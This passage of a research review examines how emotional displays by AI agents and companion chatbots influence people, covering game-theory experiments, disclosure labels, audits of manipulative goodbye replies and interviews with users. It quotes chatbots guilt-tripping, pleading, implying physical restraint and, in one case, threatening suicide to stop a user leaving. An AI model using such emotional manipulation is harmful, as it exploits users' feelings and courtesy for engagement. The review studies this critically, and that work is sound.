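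Players also partly chose their own outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a strategy and a display pattern, but they could not randomly assign who would exploit the agent in round 8. Someone who is still cooperating with an extortionist late in the game may be unusually patient or trusting. Because displays can affect who reaches each outcome, the score may compare joy between different kinds of people.

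The first round offers a partial check, because players reported how they felt about it before seeing any displays. Generous agents always cooperate in that round, so about 165 players either reached mutual cooperation or exploited the agent. Their selfless feelings after that round should not have differed between display patterns. A difference would point to a problem with the groups, but Angelika-Nikita and colleagues do not report these answers separately.

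The statistical test also treats all the reports as independent, although each person contributed 20 and someone who is generally cheerful may choose joy every time. Assuming independence therefore exaggerates the certainty of the result, though it probably doesn't explain it away. In the worst case, a person's 20 reports would carry only as much information as one. Dividing G² by 20 as a rough correction still leaves about 12 for each strategy, a value that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 simple comparisons.

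Angelika-Nikita and colleagues write that the effect on feelings persists in repeated interactions. They combined all 20 rounds in their analysis, so it shows that the effect occurred at some point in the repeated game but does not test whether it grew or faded as players learned more about the agent's behavior. In their slides, the researchers also say that the finding needs replication and that they had no objective measure of feeling.

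### Measuring reactions without asking

In *Physiological evidence for a dual process model*, Choi, de Melo and colleagues (2014) recorded skin conductance and heart rate while people played against expressive agents. Both measures are harder to fake than an answer on a screen. Sweat makes the fingertips conduct electricity better, and people sweat more when emotionally aroused, whether the emotion is pleasant or not. The heart slows briefly when something catches a person's attention, and tends to slow more if that thing is unpleasant.

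Before playing, participants looked at 36 pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. The researchers used skin responses to these pictures to divide people into highly sensitive and less sensitive groups. They expected the agent's displays to affect the first group mostly through feelings and the second mostly through inferences about the agent's intentions.

In the main experiment, people played 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against each of three agents. All three followed tit-for-tat and differed only in their displays. The table shows how often each group cooperated.

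| Agent's displays | Highly sensitive players | Less sensitive players |
|---|---|---|
| "Soft": joy after mutual cooperation, regret after exploiting the player | 38.2% | 30.9% |
| "Strong": anger after being exploited, sadness after mutual defection | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| All four of these displays | 32.0% | 52.0% |

The highly sensitive players cooperated most with the soft agent and least with the strong one, as expected if people catch an agent's emotions and good feelings encourage cooperation. The less sensitive players took advantage of the soft agent, which shows regret but never anger, and were more careful with the strong one, as people might be if they treat displays as information. These players cooperated most with the agent whose displays revealed the most about what it wanted.

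The physical measurements fit this account. When highly sensitive players exploited an agent, an angry reaction aroused them more and slowed their hearts more than a neutral face did. Less sensitive players reacted much less. In a pilot experiment with 79 people, highly sensitive players also rated an agent with cooperative displays as friendlier and more reliable than one with competitive displays. Less sensitive players drew no clear distinction, although the two groups cooperated about equally often.

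This evidence makes contagion harder to dismiss, but it is fragile. The cooperation figures come from only 15 highly sensitive and 21 less sensitive players, although the researchers recruited 50. The published tests have degrees of freedom that match 50 people, not 36, and the paper does not explain the difference. Sensitivity was also not randomly assigned, so the groups may differ in other ways. Choi and colleagues cite research that links high skin reactivity to sustained attention and continued processing of new information, which might affect how players reason as well as how they feel.

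The study also can't confirm the findings about selfless feelings, because skin conductance indicates how aroused someone is, not whether they are pleased about cooperating or about exploiting their partner. Every agent used tit-for-tat, so the study can't show how people's bodies respond to an extortionist that looks sorry.

#### Reading feelings from faces

Oudah and Wooders measured emotion with software that analyses facial expressions. Their 172 participants played against each other for at least 30 rounds, and half of them could see their partner's expressions on an avatar. These players showed more contempt and sadness after their partner defected, and less joy when they themselves defected. Neither change appeared when players could not see each other's expressions. Players who could see their partner's expressions also looked about as happy before the partner defected as before other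 choices, which Oudah and Wooders interpret as optimism that lasted until the betrayal.

The avatars did not show expressions below a set intensity, but the software still recorded faint ones. Even so, the players knew that their partner could see them, and people may make more expressive faces when they have an audience. The visible answers in the 2020 experiment posed much the same problem.

Faces are also a limited guide to what people say they feel. In *Signals of Emotion Regulation in a Social Dilemma* (Hoegen, Gratch and colleagues, 2019), pairs of people played ten rounds over a silent video link. Afterwards, they watched clips of themselves and their partners and rated the emotion in each. Automatically coded facial movements explained only about 9% of the variation in their ratings of themselves. Adding the outcome of the round raised this to 20%, which supports Angelika-Nikita and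 colleagues' decision to study feelings together with the events that prompted them.

Hoegen and colleagues also asked how much people had suppressed or exaggerated their positive expressions. Partners were poor at judging this; their ratings correlated at just 0.13 with the players' own. In *How Expression, Context and Perspective Determine Judgments of Emotion*, Han, Hoegen and colleagues (2025) warn against substituting an observer's judgement of a face for the person's own report.

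#### When people copy an agent's smile

Sensors on facial muscles test contagion more immediately, because they can detect a copied smile within about a second. Kroczek and Mühlberger (2025), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the interactive exchange of facial emotional expressions*, asked 41 people to smile, frown or keep a neutral face towards a virtual agent, which then smiled, looked angry or stayed neutral. When participants had smiled first, the muscle that raises the corners of the mouth was more active after the agent smiled than after it looked angry. This difference did not appear when they had frowned first. Participants also found the agent's smile most pleasant when they had smiled first and least pleasant when they had frowned first.

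Recordings of brain activity also showed that a response associated with evaluating emotional content was stronger for angry faces than for happy ones, but only if the participant had first directed an emotional expression at the agent. People can therefore respond physically to an artificial smile while their responses still vary with what came before it. However, Kroczek and Mühlberger told participants which expressions to make, and no money or cooperation was at stake.

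The kind of face may matter too. *Multivariate Timing and Granger Causality Analysis of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry* reports that people copied an android's frowns and smiles about as quickly as people copied each other in earlier studies. In *Rapid Facial Reactions in Response to Facial Expressions of Emotion* (Philip, Martin and Clavel, 2018), 30 participants watching faces on a screen reacted less strongly to virtual expressions of joy and anger than to real human ones. If copying a smile does make people happier, an animated agent's smile may do so less than a human partner's.

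## Whether it matters that people know the agent is a machine

In the main repeated-game experiments, the researchers told players that their partner was another person. But people who talk to a chatbot or a robot usually know that it is a machine. If that knowledge made them ignore its emotional displays, clearly labeling agents as machines would be an easy and effective way to protect people from affective manipulation.

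Researchers disagree about whether an agent's emotional displays influence people less when they know it is a machine. According to the "computers as social actors" theory of Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, people automatically treat a machine with a face or a voice like another person because this saves mental effort. A program's display of regret should therefore influence people as much as a person's would. Jim Blascovich and colleagues argue instead that people respond more strongly the more of a mind they attribute to their partner, so a face should influence them less if they believe no person controls it.

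De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, review brain research that seems to support Blascovich's view. In several games, playing with a human rather than a computer led to more activity in the brain regions people use to work out what others are thinking. But Kircher and colleagues found this difference in brain activity without any difference in cooperation.

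Knowing that an agent is a machine protects people from a misleading smile only if it weakens the smile's influence on them. People might treat machines less generously whatever their faces show, but that would not provide this protection. To test for it, researchers have to vary both the display and what people believe about the partner, then check whether the effect of the display depends on the belief.

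### The same program, described as a machine or a person

De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale ran two experiments that varied both the emotional displays and what participants were told about the other player. In the first, the 20-round tit-for-tat game, cooperation averaged 69% and 55% for the two display patterns. Those averages combine participants who were told they were playing a program "designed to make decisions just like other people" with participants who were told that another participant controlled the face.

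In the second experiment, 78 people did the task from the 2011 negotiation study, selling phones to an opponent that looked either angry or neutral. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that participants' beliefs in the earlier study were unclear, partly because the agents had human names such as Ethan.

The table gives the averages for the 84 and 72 people in the main analyses.

| | Told it was a program | Told it was a person |
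|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with cooperative displays | 64% | 73% |
| Cooperation with competitive displays | 54% | 55% |
| Points conceded to an angry face | 167 | 287 |
| Points conceded to a neutral face | 157 | 102 |

In both experiments, the displays had a significant effect only on people who thought they faced a person (p = 0.026 for cooperation and 0.003 for concessions). De Melo and colleagues conclude that displays have more influence when people believe the displays come from a human. But they tested each group separately and did not report whether the effect differed significantly between the groups.

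The published figures allow a rough check. Displays changed cooperation by 18 percentage points with supposed people and 10 with programs. The t-values imply standard errors of about 8 and 9 points for these effects, so the 8-point difference between them has a standard error of √(8² + 9²), or about 12 points. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. In the negotiation, anger raised concessions by 185 points with supposed people and about 10 with programs. That difference of about 175 points is 2.4 times its standard error, and chance would produce one that large only about 2% of the time.

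There is reasonable evidence that a machine label weakens the effect of anger, but very little that it weakens the effect of cooperative displays. This would make sense if anger works as a threat, since people may expect a program to keep making whatever offers its designer chose. A smile after mutual cooperation can still be a clue to a program's strategy. But in the negotiation, about a third of the difference in anger's effect between the human and machine labels arose because people conceded less to a neutral person than to a neutral program. The threat explanation does not account for this part of the difference.

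The descriptions also only modestly changed how human the partner seemed. On a scale from 1 to 7, partners described as people were rated 4.9 in the game and 3.8 in the negotiation, while those described as programs were rated 4.1 and 3.0. Some participants may have doubted that their partner was a person, which would make a real effect of belief harder to detect.

*Agent or Avatar*, by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, also reports these experiments, but with a different emphasis. It argues that animated characters can stand in for people in research because participants responded to them much as they would to humans. The two papers use the same participants, so they are not separate evidence for either theory.

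### Larger experiments with conflicting patterns

*Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (de Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger experiment in which 281 people played three rounds with each of 18 partners. Half of the partners were supposedly human and half were programs, and each type included cooperative, neutral and competitive displays. The software made the participants' choices in the first two rounds so that everyone saw the key expressions, and participants chose freely only in the third.

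The partner's emotional displays and supposed identity had effects of similar size on cooperation (partial eta squared of 0.058 and 0.052). This time the researchers tested whether one effect depended on the other, and it did (p = 0.002). People cooperated more with supposed humans than with programs when the displays were cooperative or neutral, but not when they were competitive. The displays therefore made more difference when people thought their partner was human, as Blascovich's theory predicts.

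De Melo and colleagues' 2019 experiment on culture and emotion produced a different pattern. They recruited 945 people in the United States and Japan to play 20 rounds against a tit-for-tat script, which they described as either a participant or an autonomous machine. The partner's face was typical of either the player's own country or the other one.

When the face was from the other country, players cooperated in 41% of rounds with supposed humans and 34% with machines. The gap was significant when the displays were competitive or neutral, but not when they were cooperative. The interaction between the displays and whether the partner was a supposed human or a machine was significant, though not by much (p = 0.032). The paper gives this interaction an effect size of 0.16, but its other figures imply about 0.016.

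The data are too imprecise to support De Melo and colleagues' claim that people cooperated just as much with machines as with humans when the displays were cooperative. The comparison involved about 135 people, so the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points in either direction, which is larger than the average gap of 7 points.

When the partner's face was from their own country, players cooperated about equally with partners they thought were human and partners they thought were machines. The effect of the emotional displays did not detectably differ between the two.

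| Experiment | Supposed humans received more cooperation | No detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cooperative and neutral displays | Competitive displays |
| 2019, face from the other country | Competitive and neutral displays | Cooperative displays |
| 2019, face from the player's own country | Never | All displays |

Emotional displays mattered more with supposed humans in the 2018 study, more with machines in one half of the 2019 experiment, and about equally with both in the other half. The designs may explain some of these differences. In the 2018 study, each person could compare many partners but had only one free choice with each, whereas a 20-round game gives people time to overcome an initial prejudice against a friendly machine. Nobody has tested this explanation, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

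The emotional displays had a much steadier effect. In both halves of the 2019 experiment, cooperation averaged about 45% with cooperative displays and 29% with competitive ones. That 16-point gap is more than twice the average 7-point drop in cooperation with machines that had a face from the other country.

Evidence from other tasks also suggests that people respond to displays from obvious machines. Horstmann and colleagues' Nao robot was plainly a machine, yet some people left it switched on when it pleaded with them. In Terada and Takeuchi's ultimatum game, a changing face raised students' offers about as much when they played against a robot as when they thought the face showed a person's reactions.

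### Less generosity towards machines in general

People tend to behave more selfishly towards machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey by March of more than 90 experiments, in which people acted more selfishly when computer players were present and were often able to exploit them. It also describes research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much with a machine as with another person.

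In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that people offered less to a program than to a person even when another person supposedly stood to gain, so a machine's having no use for money may not fully explain the bias. They had 194 people propose how to divide 20 lottery tickets, either with another participant or with a program that decided on another participant's behalf. People offered an average of 7.1 tickets to participants and 6.3 to programs.

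This difference was about the same in a version of the game where a refusal could not reduce the proposer's share, so fear of rejection doesn't explain it. De Melo and colleagues suggest that a program makes the person it represents seem more distant. Mistaken expectations may also contribute to selfishness in other games. In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, groups had to raise enough money to avoid a shared loss, and participants wrongly expected artificial agents to contribute less than people.

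Acting selfishly towards a machine gives people little protection against manipulation. The players who cooperated less with foreign-looking machines in 2019 still responded to the machines' displays. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) also cites a review of 23 studies that used robots and virtual agents to encourage helpful behaviour. Just over half reported positive effects, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive.

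### Labels on messages from language models

More recent experiments use written sympathy instead of animated faces. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and read a reply from a language model. Some were told that a person had written the reply, and others that an AI had. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when told they came from a person, and those replies also led to more positive and fewer negative feelings. The positive feelings included comfort and happiness, and the negative ones anger and distress, according to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*.

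An AI label weakens a reply's effect on people's feelings, but only moderately. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, puts the label's original effect on perceived empathy at about a third of a standard deviation. Zhao's replication, a class project with 272 people in the final analysis, found nearly half a standard deviation. Replies labeled as AI still scored about 8.5 out of 10 for empathy, compared with 9.2 for those labeled as human.

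The label had less effect on people who judged advice meant for someone else. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had 641 people rate relationship advice by humans and by GPT-4, with labels that did not always match the real author. The AI label lowered average quality ratings by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on a five-point scale, not a significant difference by the researchers' strict standard. GPT-4's advice scored 0.4 points higher than human advice whatever the label. A second experiment with 500 people also produced little evidence of a bias against the AI label. Perhaps the author matters less to readers who don't need the comfort themselves. The researchers had chosen the most human-sounding texts, so their results may not apply to more obviously artificial ones.

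Labeling a conversation partner as an AI or a human can also change how much people say. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had students exchange answers to personal questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, using responses from either people or a language model. Students who thought their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it, but they still grew closer to it during the exchange.

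The effect on choices is less clear, but a label does make a difference when people can choose who will comfort them. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between a reply from a person and one from an AI, both truthfully labelled. In three studies, they chose the person between 57% and 62% of the time. Yet when they chose the AI, they rated its replies as more empathic than the human ones and felt more heard. The AI's advantage was nearly one point on a seven-point scale in two studies, but only about 0.2 points when the human replies came from a set selected for quality.

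These experiments don't establish whether a label stops a sympathetic message from changing what people do next, such as how much they give or whom they trust. Kleinert and colleagues included a game in which participants could trust their partner with money, but did not analyse it because nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, an extreme ceiling effect. Anwar and Georgalos note that researchers have hardly tested communication between people and AI partners in repeated games.

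### What a disclosure label can change

Laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are AI inform users about the source of an emotional display but not its accuracy. A player who learns that a regretful extortionist is a program still doesn't know that it will exploit them again in about half of the next rounds. The label might make the player more suspicious, but they would be just as suspicious of a program whose regret reliably preceded cooperation. De Melo and colleagues point out that players in the first agency experiment could earn more when the researchers deceived them about their partner, because the tit-for-tat agent rewarded cooperation.

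People also have to notice a label and remember it. Festor and colleagues reminded participants three times of what they had been told about the author, yet excluded 288 of the original 931 for failing to recall their instructions. If the groups started out about equal in size, roughly one in seven people given the AI label failed this check. More people would probably miss or forget a line of small print in an app.

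A designer can also offset the AI label with a more expressive agent. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, the language model gave more personal details than the human partners did, which seems to explain why students felt closer to it when they thought it was human. These details were fictional, because the researchers had instructed the model to invent six students and answer as each of them. Participants who were correctly told that their partner was an AI read the same invented details and still grew closer to it.

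In Rubin and colleagues' studies, participants who suspected that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less empathic and supportive. If AI-written sympathy becomes common, people may start to doubt sincere, unlabeled messages from real people too.

Disclosure probably helps most before a conversation begins, when people can still go elsewhere. Even then, people in Wenger and colleagues' studies chose the AI about 40% of the time. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day already knows what it is, so reminders add no information. The labelling experiments involved only brief exchanges, so they can't show whether knowing that a partner is a machine still affects people's feelings after months of use.

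## Companion chatbots: displays in products and over longer use

Some people become attached to a companion chatbot that they know is a machine. The company that runs it has a financial interest in that attachment, because a company that depends on subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising usually earns more when people stay longer. The researchers who ran the laboratory games, by contrast, gained nothing when a player kept cooperating with an extortionate agent that displayed regret.

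### How the apps replied to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a working paper from August 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, and found farewells in between 12% and 23% of the conversations in each of three collections. The share was higher in conversations with more messages and passed 50% in some of the longest. A goodbye is therefore a sign that an engaged user is about to leave, and software can easily detect it.

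The researchers then tested six popular apps, with 200 short conversations for each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, after which the researchers sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They classified as manipulative 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

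Of the manipulative replies, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user for an answer (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), described physically stopping the user (13%) or ignored the user's goodbye (3%). These figures add up to 107%, so some replies evidently belonged to more than one category.

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish, and the share across all 1,200 replies is 31%. The two raters almost always agreed, but they had devised the categories themselves, and their agreement doesn't settle whether "You're leaving already?" is manipulation or ordinary friendliness. The audit tested only new conversations, with no real users, so it can't show how often a regular user meets such replies.

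In *Playing Games with My Heart*, a separate team (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reported similar behaviour in a smaller check of five companion apps, carried out in November 2025. Only Replika had been in the earlier audit. The researchers told each app that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi's reply began "Wait, please don't go!" and said that it would miss the user deeply. Replika and Linky asked for reasons. HiWaifu's character made a slightly reproachful remark but then walked away, and Paradot sent only a picture of a blank face. One message per app is enough to show that such replies occur outside the original six apps, but not to estimate how common they are.

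### Which replies kept people talking

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot built on GPT-4. Participants then had to send one of three farewells. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or with one of five lines modelled on the audit. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

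In a later experiment, 1,137 other people only read a farewell and a reply, and imagined that the exchange came from an app they used. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would want to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. The table combines the averages from both experiments.

| Type of reply | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Wish to stop using the app | Wish to speak badly of it |
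|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Leaving hurts the chatbot | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

People stayed longer after each of the five lines than after the neutral goodbye. The paper reports that engagement rose by "up to 14×", based on the number of messages people sent after the line that hinted at something more. In absolute terms, people sent about three more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer.

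Jessie's line, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," expresses hardly any emotion. The most openly emotional line, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", kept people only 26 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye. The experiment therefore shows that an emotional plea can delay someone's departure, but its most striking result came from a simple cliffhanger.

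The experimenters also told participants when to say goodbye, rather than letting them decide, and invited them to keep chatting if they wished. Someone with their own reason to leave might ignore a plea that a paid participant answers out of interest. But participants had known Jessie for only about 15 minutes, and a plea might have more effect on someone who has talked to the same companion for months.

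#### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase in engagement, although several of the lines seemed designed to produce guilt. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five lines, but not the extra time, perhaps because angry people wrote short retorts and left. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the cliffhanger. After the needy plea, it worked in the opposite direction, which the researchers took as a sign that neediness put people off.

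Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the cliffhanger with a neutral goodbye after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. Conversation length made no detectable difference. The cliffhanger raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged.

Curiosity still explains less than the paper suggests. In this experiment it statistically accounted for only 6 or 7 extra seconds and about 0.3 of a message. That is less than a tenth of the cliffhanger's total effect, if that effect was roughly the same as before. People rated their curiosity only after the conversation, which may have made the ratings less accurate. Many may also have replied simply because Jessie had said there was more to come.

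Politeness was probably another reason people kept writing. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied after one of the five lines. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they did so politely or otherwise softened their reply. More than half of those who received the needy plea answered courteously. One person assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". People can evidently feel they should say goodbye politely without feeling guilty, and perhaps without believing that the chatbot has feelings.

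#### The cost to the company

Needy and coercive replies made people much more inclined to leave the app for good. They also made people more willing to say the company deserved to be sued. Those ratings were 31 for the needy plea and 37 for physical restraint, compared with 17 for a neutral goodbye. The cliffhanger had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, participants rated all five lines, including the cliffhanger, as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. This suggests something slightly different from the paper's conclusion that subtle tactics escape notice: participants noticed the cliffhanger but didn't mind it enough to leave. A company that watched its figures closely might therefore drop the emotional pleas and keep the cliffhanger. But the participants were reacting to one imagined exchange, and had no account to cancel or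 companion to lose.

### Sixteen young adults and their companions

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were 18 to 25. The relationships had lasted from about a month to two years, and six had ended. Thirteen participants also shared parts of their chat history. Six of the 16 had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than dedicated companion apps.

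Several participants described displays of need. One woman's companion on the app Maoxiang kept asking whether she really loved him and rejected her assurances. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it. A third participant said that when she was about to delete Replika, her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything".

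In the most serious case, a 21-year-old woman had started a relationship with a Character.AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel. She didn't know the book, and the character at first seemed like a gentleman. It later insulted her and objected to her clothes. When she tried to end the relationship, it said it would kill itself if she left. She left, but said that the threat had frightened her and that she was now afraid to try another such relationship.

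Another participant's companion on the app BIMOBIMO blocked her during arguments until she won him back. This took many messages, so she quickly reached her free daily limit and had to pay for more. This is the most direct link in the study between a display of anger and a company's income, although it rests on one person's account.

A sample of this kind can show that a behaviour occurs, what it looks like in context and how someone interpreted it. A single well-documented threat shows that a companion product can make one, but not how common such threats are. Even if the 16 people had been a random sample of users, one case among them would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 30%. The sample was far from random, because Chen and Hiniker recruited people through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and contacted some who had already written publicly about their relationships.

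The "diary" was also retrospective. Participants spent a week looking back through their conversations for key moments, including tense ones, and chose which to share. This favours memorable exchanges. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how the displays affected participants' wellbeing.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports that the same 16 people gave a more mixed picture of their relationships as a whole. Participants credited their companions with better moods, milder symptoms of mental illness and new social skills. Some also compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit, or said they had become less interested in dating people. Four made statements suggesting that their companion might one day exist beyond the digital world. A person may thus benefit from a companion overall and still be the target of a manipulative display.

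### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

To show how emotional displays affect people over time, an experiment must assign them to more or less expressive chatbots and follow them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports what appears to be the largest trial to vary the displays, with 2,028 UK adults. Participants talked to a version of the language model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

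The researchers controlled the model's manner with a steering vector, a pattern they added to its internal activity. At positive strengths, the model became "relationship-seeking". It joked, simulated emotion, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. At negative strengths, it became cold and formal. Each participant talked to the model at one of five strengths from −1 to +1, where zero left the model unchanged. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

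The table compares the two positive strengths with the two negative ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference with relationship-seeking models | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Benefit faded |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with these models |
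| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with these models |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | No clear change |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier answers |

Repetition weakened some effects of the emotional displays but not others. Much of the pleasure wore off within a month, while attachment, measured by sadness at parting, if anything grew. Earlier experiments could not have detected this difference because they studied only single encounters. The effects were strongest at a moderate strength of +0.5, and people found the most effusive version less appealing.

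Kirk and colleagues see this as an early sign of dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. Based on each person's trends over the month, they found this pattern in 23% of participants. One more person showed it for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, or roughly 25% compared with 21%. The effect was about twice as large when people also discussed personal matters.

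"Dependence" is a strong word for this evidence. The researchers measured wanting with a single question about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. The researchers also sorted people by whether two noisy trends pointed up or down, which will place some in the group by chance. Because they fixed the schedule and paid for each completed week, they could not observe whether people would use the product more than they meant to, which is the most important sign of dependence.

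At the end of the study, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. On average, they were no more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking models than to the cold ones. The rate was highest for the moderately warm version, but it also rose for the coldest.

Warmth had no detectable effect on mental health over the month. Its estimated effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. This rules out even a modest average benefit or harm over four weeks in the general population, but it provides little evidence about lonely or ill people, or about longer use. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

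The steering vector also changed humour, flattery and invented life stories, so the trial can't isolate the effect of simulated emotion. The displays were not designed to keep anyone from leaving. The trial therefore tests the effect of a warm manner, which may or may not be manipulative, rather than the effect of the pleas and threats found in the audit and the interviews.

### Studies that varied use instead of displays

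Other long studies varied how people used a chatbot, or how much, but did not specifically vary the emotions it displayed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week randomised study that varied the mode of interaction and the type of task. A different mode can make a chatbot sound more expressive, but it also changes much else. Participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they socialised less with other people and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the changes in loneliness and socialising, because every group used a chatbot.

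People who spent longer with the chatbot in that study were lonelier and more dependent, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). But they chose how long to talk, and loneliness may have led them to talk more. The same paper describes a five-week study that encouraged 89 people to use a general chatbot socially for ten minutes a day, and a 12-week study that followed 28 new users of Replika. Neither can show the effect of a particular display, because the first prescribed an amount and style of use and the second only observed people.

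Chen and Hiniker also cite a 2026 randomised experiment by Jiang and colleagues on companion use and real-life romance. It found that, for some groups, investing in a relationship with a companion took time and energy away from relationships with people. This is evidence of a possible harm from the product as a whole, since a companion could have that effect just by being pleasant and always available, without pleading with users to stay.

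*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, calls large-scale and longer-term evidence "rare but growing". It is rare in large part because the conversations are private and researchers outside the companies seldom see them. In *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, Lindahl (2026) reported in November that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is trying two ways around this. The team is reading court documents from cases of alleged harm by chatbots, and having AI systems play users in simulated conversations to see how attachments might develop.

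The project has not yet reported results, and each method has a limit. Lawsuits record the most serious outcomes, so they can show how a relationship went wrong but not how often this happens. A simulated user can draw out a chatbot's pleas over hundreds of simulated days, but it loses no real time and any sadness it expresses is simulated too. Simulations are therefore better for studying what a product does than how people respond.

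### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Researchers disagree about whether heavy chatbot use can be called an addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that it can. Their three types are escapist role play, attachment to a "pseudosocial" companion and endless rounds of questions. They compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict with other parts of life and relapse after trying to stop (UBC Engineering, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot*).

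The posts show that some people describe their use as an addiction, and that it disrupts their work or relationships. But people who post about being addicted poorly represent users in general, and nobody examined them clinically.

Recent reviews are more cautious. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, although many researchers borrow criteria from gambling, gaming or internet use. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, which examined what happens when people lose a companion chatbot or a company alters it, concludes that the evidence on emotional dependency does not establish a clinical disorder. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions the concept of "ChatGPT addiction".

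Dependence on companion chatbots is hard to measure. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions a survey in which researchers used their own questionnaire and found "light to moderate dependence" in 76% of 1,000 companion users. With a rate that high, the questionnaire may be picking up ordinary fondness or habit. An October 2026 editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, suggests looking instead for people who can't adapt when a particular AI relationship changes or ends, and whose distress persists. The editorial presents this as a proposal to test, not an established syndrome.

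The evidence for attachment is stronger than the evidence for addiction. People report missing their companions, grieving for them and feeling sad at parting, and the four-week trial shows that a warmer chatbot increases some of these feelings. Such attachment is not necessarily harmful. According to Harvard D3, De Freitas distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind that involves anxiety and may arise when a companion responds inconsistently. On that view, the BIMOBIMO companion that kept blocking its user would be more worrying than one that was only affectionate.

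Affective manipulation does not require addiction. A plea that keeps someone online for another half-minute against their wishes exploits their good manners, even if they never think of the app again. The lack of a diagnosis weakens claims about how severe the harm is, but does not affect claims that the displays occur and influence people.

### Where the displays come from

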